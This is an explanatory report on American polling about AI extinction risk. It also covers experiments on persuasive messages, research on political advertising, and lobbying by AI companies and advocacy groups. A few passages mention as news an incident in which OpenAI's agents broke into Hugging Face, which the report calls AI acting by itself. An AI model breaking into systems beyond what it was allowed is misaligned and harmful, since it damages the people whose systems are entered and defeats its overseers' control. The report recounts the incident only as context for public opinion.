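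People who use AI more, or say they know more about it, are more likely to worry that it will end humanity. In the same YouGov survey, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 in which 36 percent were concerned about it, rising to 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. These results fit poorly with the idea that people fear AI only out of ignorance. But frequent users may differ from other people in age and in what they read, and respondents rated their own knowledge.

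Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of adults in the United States and in Italy said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In South Korea, only 16 percent did. People could have had any concern in mind, including jobs or privacy, so the results don't show which countries fear extinction most.

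### People fear other people more

Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. In a CBS News and YouGov poll that did not make people choose, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

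These answers came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the most vivid examples the public had seen of AI acting by itself. Even so, a third of adults put autonomous agents first, a large share for a danger that few people outside the field discussed before 2023.

The ABC poll included extinction in a longer list of risks. The share who saw a high risk was 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent for the loss of many jobs, 62 percent for people becoming unable to make decisions without AI, and 54 percent for greater economic inequality. Extinction had the lowest share of the risks the report lists. People may consider extinction less likely than job losses and still think it more important to prevent.

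AI-safety advocates who campaign only on loss of control are focusing on the public's second concern, after misuse. This ranking matters more for slogans than for legislation, because a bill that requires testing and incident reports can address both risks. It doesn't help advocates of light-touch regulation much either, since people who fear misuse also want rules.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

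Support for restraint is broad, but the share who want a full stop depends on the other options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. Politico offered a simpler choice, and 48 percent said AI was already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that another 22 percent did not know.

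Politico's poll had no good answer for respondents who want companies to continue more carefully, so many of those who chose a pause would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. The 48 percent figure is therefore not evidence that nearly half the country would prefer a halt to milder measures.

The Straits Times reports that 55 percent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing down would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. That leaves about a third with no opinion, even though 69 percent said they had followed news about companies calling for a slowdown.

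CBS News found that very few people wanted AI stopped completely, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and many hoped for medical discoveries. Quinnipiac's 30 percent is consistent with this, because its option was temporary and applied only to powerful systems. That option is closest to Sanders' pause until a regulator exists. Neither poll asked about a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave existing products in place. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a separate survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

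Competition with China is the main argument against slowing down, and polls seem to conflict on how much it persuades people. Most respondents to the CBS poll said the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when a Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Many people evidently want both, and will support either goal when asked about it alone. The forced choice is more useful to a legislator who has to choose, but "safely and responsibly" is an easy phrase to agree with.

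Independent safety standards were even more popular. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favour and 9 percent against, using a question that mentioned the standards might slow development. Including a drawback makes the question better than most, but slower development is a minor drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. None of these polls measured whether people would accept higher prices or a smaller pension fund.

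### Whether concern has grown

Polls show a trend reliably only if they repeat the same question, and YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46 percent of 20,810 adults very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov found 43 percent of 1,989. A late-2024 survey described by MarketingProfs used almost the same words and found 36 percent. Concern seems to have drifted down as the first shock of ChatGPT wore off, although the late-2024 survey may come from a different pollster.

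Concern has since risen again, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61 percent in 2026. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45 percent to 44 percent.

Other poll results have hardly changed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the share was roughly the same in August 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos had already found that about six in ten saw AI as a threat to humanity, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). In March 2026, Quinnipiac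 University Poll (2026) found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September the share was 53 percent.

Demand for regulation also looks stable. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, two-thirds of respondents to the ABC poll said the government was not doing enough.

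Quinnipiac's 73 percent is not directly comparable with its first result on the subject, from May 2023, when 54 percent said AI would threaten humanity. The earlier question made people choose between AI threatening humanity and AI helping it, and 31 percent chose helping. Somebody who expects AI to help on balance can still be concerned about survival, so the later question would have produced a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

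The events of 2026 changed public opinion less than one would expect from the headlines. A large majority had already told pollsters that AI could be dangerous, so the figure had limited room to rise. The news may have made existing worries stronger or more urgent, but a poll that only measures whether people agree would not detect that.

### The parties

The gap between liberals and conservatives is growing, and existential risk may be becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did. Politico's poll suggests this has only begun. In that poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 percent of Trump voters. In each group, 17 percent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media's breakdown shows the biggest difference in the next category, with 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters calling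 the risk significant.

The gap is wider in the ABC poll, where 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. But its score combined 16 worries, so it could easily have masked disagreement about extinction.

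Liberals may have become more worried because Trump opposes restrictions on AI and appears with the people who build it. The timing fits this explanation, but YouGov's polls can't establish the cause. YouGov also didn't poll the same people each time, and some people who call themselves liberal in 2026 did not in 2023.

Voters in both parties lean toward restricting AI, Democrats more strongly than Republicans. A pause was favored by 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters, while 40 percent of Trump voters wanted development to continue. CNA reports that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Republican legislators who vote for AI rules are therefore siding with most of their party's voters, though they may be opposing its president.

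Neither party has won the public's trust on the issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Trump's disapproval rating was 67 percent. In the ABC poll, 26 percent trusted the Democrats more, 19 percent the Republicans, and 49 percent trusted neither.

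Results differ considerably when a pollster doesn't offer "neither" as an answer. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51 percent named the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. The ABC result implies that about half of these respondents had no real preference and either guessed or chose the party they usually support.

People are similarly sceptical about the companies, with 74 percent telling Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But about half of Politico's respondents thought that leaders who warn about extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent thought they were marketing their products.

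### How much the issue matters to voters

Voters who believe that AI could kill everyone may still care more about other issues. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues.

People may give extinction low priority, despite its severity, because they expect it to be far off or beyond any politician's control. Some may also believe in it less firmly than they believe their rent will go up. Whatever the reason, a candidate in early June had little to gain by talking mainly about extinction.

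Most other polls can't measure salience because they ask people to rate each concern separately, which lets them call everything important. Asking for their top two issues makes them choose. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also did about the environment and economic growth.

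The Argument took its survey before the Hugging Face break-in, so AI may have become more important to voters by election day. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for the magazine, worried that only a crisis would make voters care more. The magazine's director of political data compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. On this view, a low ranking in June is weak evidence of how voters would react to a real disaster.

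When AI affects votes, the reason may have little to do with extinction. The ABC poll found that 66 percent opposed building new data centres, which house the computers that run AI, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community. CNA reports that 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60 percent who said that about illegal immigration. A campaign for frontier-model rules can draw on both concerns, but a candidate who wins that way has no clear mandate on existential risk. Exit polls, which question people who have just voted, give more direct evidence of why people voted as they did.

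### How campaigns use polls

Advocacy groups commission polls because legislators take notice of them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for example, reports a survey of 2,000 adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute. The interviews took place from 29 September to 5 October 2025, shortly before the institute published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The method looks reasonable, with weighting to match the national population and a margin of error of 2.2 points. But a sponsor can choose the questions and timing and leave disappointing answers unpublished, and the margin of error does not account for the effects of those choices.

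Even a respected pollster can bias answers through the background it includes in a question. In 2023 YouGov found 69 percent support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the question, YouGov told respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter asking for the pause and repeated their concern about "profound risks to society and humanity", but gave no reason to oppose a pause. The result shows how people react to the signatories' case, but it probably overstates how many people wanted a pause before YouGov asked.

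Most Californians knew little about SB 1047, the state's 2024 safety bill for frontier AI developers, so polls by both supporters and opponents had to describe it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". A clear majority of respondents supported the bill.

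The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents in its poll that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI. It said small start-ups could face billions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. More respondents opposed the bill as described than supported it.

Both descriptions of the bill were selective, and the chamber's was also misleading. The institute left out the costs and every argument against the bill. The chamber gave only arguments against it and suggested that it would ruin start-ups, although it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each description also made one answer more likely, since few people would say they oppose precautions against catastrophe or want to be governed by bureaucrats.

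The institute then worked with Dean Ball, a policy analyst and one of the bill's best-known critics, on wording that both could accept. Supporters of the bill still clearly outnumbered opponents. This is the most persuasive survey because neither side could blame the result on a loaded question. It suggests that the chamber got its result because of how it described the bill, and that the bill's popularity in other polls was not due entirely to supporters' wording.

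Polls with agreed wording still have limits. Respondents gave an opinion moments after first hearing about the bill. In a real campaign, they would have heard both sides' advertisements for weeks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, and a poll that records only approval could not have measured how many Californians would hold the veto against him.

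## Experiments on what changes people's minds

The polls on SB 1047 suggest that people judge a bill differently depending on how a pollster describes it, but they can't show how much the description matters, because each pollster questioned different people. Similarly, when a poll finds that people who have read about extinction are more worried than people who haven't, the reading may have worried them, or they may have sought it out because they were already worried.

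Random assignment removes the second explanation. A computer randomly assigns what each person reads, so the groups are alike on average in age, politics, earlier worries and traits that nobody measured. Researchers estimate a message's effect by subtracting the other group's average answer from the average answer of those who read it.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics such as Gebru argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

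One randomly chosen group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present problems and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across the three sets. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

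The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and a dash means the article gives no result.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
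| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stay put. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent test by luck.

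Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a slight rise that could easily be due to chance, and its estimate is precise enough to make a fall of 0.42 unlikely. But the third study included no Britons, so an effect that occurs only in Britain is still possible.

These results are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people less worried about bias or lost jobs. In every group, people still thought present harms more likely than existential ones. But the distraction objection is often about how legislators, editors or research funders divide their time and money, which the experiments did not test. For example, a committee that spends its only hearing on extinction has none left for biased hiring software, even if its members are very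 worried about both.

Hoes described the finding carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. But *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the distraction claim as simply false. The post fairly points out that Hoes is unlikely to have slanted the paper towards AI-safety advocates, since she had announced it by calling extinction fears "sci-fi doom".

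The comparison with people who read nothing is a weakness, because any alarming news about AI might have raised some of the ratings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a better comparison, in which Field randomly gave the AI experts he surveyed one of four readings, with a Wired article about AI that avoided existential risk as the baseline. But 111 experts in four groups is fewer than 30 per group. If answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, groups that small can reliably detect only differences well above half a point, roughly twice the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found.

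### Longer warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, one of which warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The analysis covers the 97 who passed a reading test. After reading the packet, they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe.

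The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For AI's effect on society, the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing, the factor was about 37. A Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of a change, so even a large one can reflect a modest shift in opinion. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the belief closest to existential risk.

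This part of the study compared participants' answers before and after the reading, with no control group. The questions about safety testing differed between the two rounds, and everyone received them in the same order, so some of the lost confidence could come from the questions themselves. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because participants answered the same question both times.

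The main experiment randomly assigned another 718 people to read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, written either in language that made the systems sound human or in plainer terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The choice of language made little difference. Across both technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured the hypothesis of no effect, and the other was inconclusive. One exposure to mild language of this kind barely affects opinion, though years of repetition could have more effect. Critics may still be right that stronger phrases, such as Clark's "real and mysterious creature", are misleading.

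The audience at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 heard a much longer case for concern. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Soares helped to measure his own effect on the audience, since he and Kestin report its answers before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

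The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, partly because participants chose among seven ranges, and a median can move a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

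The mean rose most among the 15 participants who had heard only a little about the arguments, by 12 points, compared with 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up, but ten people are too few to conclude anything about experts in general.

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have revised their answer because they had thought about it for longer. Others may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The organisers could have drawn lots for seats and sent the same two surveys to people who missed out. This would have controlled for the extra time to think, but not for any pressure to agree with the speaker.

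Only about half of the 180 people who attended are in the matched group, and those who were unimpressed may have been less likely to fill in the second form. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject. The result makes it plausible that an hour of argument can persuade interested newcomers, but it's poor evidence about people who see a campaign advertisement without having sought out the subject.

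### Which messages people choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers are an interested party because Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public behind rules on AI, and a third author works for the campaign agency Blue State.

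The messages covered six themes, with three messages for each. Every respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. The themes finished in this order:

- Messages about jobs scored highest on average.
- Messages about children came close behind, and all three did well.
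- Weapons of mass destruction, the theme nearest to national security, had modest appeal and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Inequality and mental health did worse.
- Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

The ranking of six themes leaves out competition with China and distrust of AI companies, two of the arguments that campaigners use most.

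The ranking also doesn't show that any message changed an opinion. The survey had no control group that saw no messages, and the researchers didn't measure views on regulation before and after people read them. People may have picked the jobs messages because they already agreed with them, in which case reading them would have changed little. An extinction message could still change beliefs, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did, even if it ranked last.

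Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the mental-health theme's score. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

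Trippenbach and colleagues had already concluded from their earlier polling that jobs and relationships were the best subjects for a campaign, so the test confirmed what they expected. But they had no obvious wish for extinction to fail as a subject, since they take the danger seriously and hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to audits and safety tests that also guard against catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns might achieve only parental controls on chatbots.

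The jobs messages won, but people in the focus groups rarely connected losing work with politics. They cared a great deal about it, but often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore worry people without giving them a reason to contact a legislator.

### What political advertising achieves

None of these studies measured votes. Leading the Future and Public First both support candidates, and their advertisements need not mention AI, so research on ordinary political advertising is the best guide to what effect their spending can have.

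*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports experiments run in 29 separate weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Randomly chosen groups watched one or two of that week's advertisements, while a control group watched an advertisement for car insurance. The experiments tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Results were similar for attack and positive advertisements, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

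The technology company Swayable ran 146 randomised experiments on 617 video advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. On average, an advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Individual advertisements were often 50% more effective than average, but theories about tone, emotion or messenger did little to predict which ones. Features that worked in 2018 failed in 2020. A ranking of AI messages from October 2025 may therefore have been a poor guide to what would work in the election a year later, and a campaign would do better to test its actual advertisements.

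Persuasive effects are smaller outside surveys. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters during real elections. Its best estimate is that contact has no effect on whom people vote for in a general election. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Survey participants watch the whole video and answer at once, whereas voters at home may ignore it, hear the other side's reply or forget it before election day.

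The best-known test of how quickly persuasion fades is *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011). Governor Rick Perry's campaign in Texas randomised when and how heavily about $2 million of its television and radio advertising ran in different parts of the state. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, Perry's support was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, which is effectively zero.

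The effects of arguments about policy may last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion articles. Readers' views on the article's subject shifted by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and the shift lasted at least a month. Their views on other subjects hardly changed, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that concern about one danger need not displace concern about another. Most people have thought less about AI rules than about political parties, so an essay on AI might also have a lasting effect. But readers who come to favour stricter rules may still base their votes on other issues, such as the cost of living.

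### What an average effect means in votes

In a congressional race with 300,000 voters, an advertisement with the average effect found in the 2016 experiments, 0.7 percentage points, would gain its candidate 2,100 votes. If all 2,100 people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin would change by 4,200 votes, or 1.4 points. The 95 percent range for the effect is roughly −0.7 to +2.1 points, so the advertisement could lose its candidate 2,100 votes or gain 6,300.

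The calculation also assumes that every voter watches the advertisement and remembers it on election day. If 40 percent watch it and half of the effect lasts until then, the gain falls to 420 votes, which would decide only a very close race.

Campaigns may persuade more voters in primaries, where all the candidates share a party label, than in general elections, where most voters choose by party. HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*, an article on Kalla and Broockman's work, reports that voters are more persuadable in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. It also quotes the researchers' warning that campaigns can matter in other ways, for example when a candidate changes position. An experiment on voters would not detect the influence of a donor whose money persuades the candidate.

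The 2016 experiments did not show that advertisements work differently in primaries. According to the paper's *Errata*, advertisements moved opinion of candidates by 0.123 points more in the general election than in the primaries, a difference that could be due to chance. But those were presidential primaries, with candidates as famous as Trump and Hillary Clinton. Swayable found larger effects in races for lower office, which suggests that advertising does more for candidates whom voters hardly know, as is the case for many in congressional primaries. Primaries also have fewer voters to persuade. If 60,000 people vote, an effect of 0.7 points would add 420 votes, while an effect of 2.3 points, the average in Swayable's 2018 tests, would add 1,380.

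## How advocates and companies approach legislators

Advocates and companies use advertisements to put pressure on legislators through voters. They also approach legislators and their staff directly, with emails, briefings, conferences and private conversations. Researchers have run few experiments on this kind of persuasion, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, spending records and news reports.

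### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. The emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information, and the control versions only described the think tank. The versions also differed in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

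*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial-recognition software.

Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Offices in legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as did offices in states that had done little on AI.

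These increases are relative, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control emails. If 5 in every 100 did, expert information would have raised the number to 6.4 and stories to 6.7.

Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. This shows a little more interest than opening an email, but not how a legislator would vote. An assistant may have clicked, or a legislator who wanted to know what the other side was saying, and the experiment did not measure anyone's opinion of a bill. Schiff and Schiff also ran it a year before ChatGPT appeared, and neither of the two stories they describe is about extinction, so a story about AI escaping human control might get more or less engagement.

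The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring votes in an experiment unrelated to AI. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a Southern state. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills, drawn at random from a set of 16. He could then compare their positions on the bills he had briefed them about with their positions on the rest, roughly 300 cases against 900. As the title suggests, the centre takes the results as good news about how legislators use information. But a meeting with a caucus that legislators already know is a much stronger form of contact than an email from a think tank, and they might not listen as closely to an outside campaigner.

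### The channels companies use

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked policy experts how AI companies influence US policy. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with academics and people at think tanks, but also with a current and a former congressional staffer. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels and asked which were most relevant at the time. These six came up most often:

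| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding university laboratories, or giving them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
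| Influence through the media | 7 | Shaping the coverage that policymakers read |

Only four interviewees said the same of donations and gifts. But the table counts how many people mentioned a channel and doesn't measure how much that channel changes policy. Interviewees could also see some channels more easily than others, since a staffer knows who asked for a meeting but may not know why a senator changed his mind.

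One form of agenda-setting is to move an argument into technical detail. The former staffer compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military, which knows far more about them and can always produce new ones. Another is to publish voluntary safety policies that lawmakers then use as their starting point. Wei and colleagues stress that neither is always harmful, since regulators need technical advice and some voluntary measures are good.

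Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. A majority worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which is what Andreessen and Sacks accuse the safety-minded companies of doing. One of the three said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another said developers had no reason to want such barriers yet, because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer applied by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026.

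Many of the interviewees were not neutral, because they worked for organisations that compete with companies for legislators' attention. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies could not give their own account.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles about large international AI events to identify 27 established patterns of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles are a good source for tactics that journalists notice, but a tactic can appear in many articles without changing a law.

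### Briefings, fellowships and a conference

AI-safety advocates use some of the same channels. ControlAI, a London campaign group, meets British parliamentarians individually to brief them on superintelligence, and then asks them to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025 it counted more than 100 supporters, about 7 percent of the members of both houses.

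A public signature is better evidence than a click, because a politician may have to defend it. But the statement names no particular bill, so signing it carries little political risk. Parliamentarians who agree to a briefing may also have been worried before it. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by listing the members it plans to approach and choosing at random whom to brief first, much as Zelizer did with bills.

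Philanthropists have also paid for expertise inside the US government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico described the fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network. Critics told Politico that the fellows might steer Congress to focus on the risk of extinction rather than present harms, and to favour licensing rules that would suit leading AI companies. Horizon said it did not direct its fellows' work.

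Horizon's answer deals with only part of the objection. A funder doesn't need to give instructions if it can choose people who already agree with it. A former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues made this point about industry, which can support academics with "ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". The same reasoning applies to a foundation. But congressional offices have few technical staff, and another interviewee said that some government roles go unfilled unless an outside party pays for them. It is therefore fair to compare a fellow with whoever would otherwise have advised the legislator, who might well have been a company's lobbyist. The controversy produced good evidence of who paid the fellows, but much less evidence that any fellow changed a clause in a bill.

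On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letters of 2023 and 2025, held a day-long "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Nearly 300 people came to hear Sanders and then Bannon, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The institute had prepared for the event in March by setting out 33 principles, among them that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies should answer for its effects. Such broad principles make it easier for a socialist like Sanders and a nationalist like Bannon to appear at the same event.

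Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced development. Bannon wanted to stop the exchange of chips and knowledge with China and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. These plans would be hard to combine because a treaty would require China's cooperation. Their joint appearance showed legislators that worry about AI crosses party lines, but it did not create a majority for any bill.

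Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, as Stan (2026) reports in *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*. The assembly may have prompted her, but so may Coxon's resignation a week earlier or Amodei's call for a slowdown on the Saturday in between.

Coxon's posts caught legislators' attention. Axios reports that by the following afternoon Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Congressman Ted Lieu renewed his push for a kill switch, and Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. Lieu and Sanders had already wanted such measures, and the posts gave them an opportunity to press for them.

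### Registered lobbying

In the United States, organisations that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Reports for the last quarter of 2026 are not due until January 2027, so the closest figure to a yearly total is the sum for the first nine months. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives the Financial Times's first-half figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives third-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's. A dash means that these news reports give no figure.

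| Company | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.89 million | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million | – | – |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | – | – |
| Meta | – | $5.9 million | – |

The younger companies are catching up with the older ones in lobbying spending. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in the first half of the year and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, notes that the latest rise came as the industry faced criticism from both parties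 and the prospect of more regulation.

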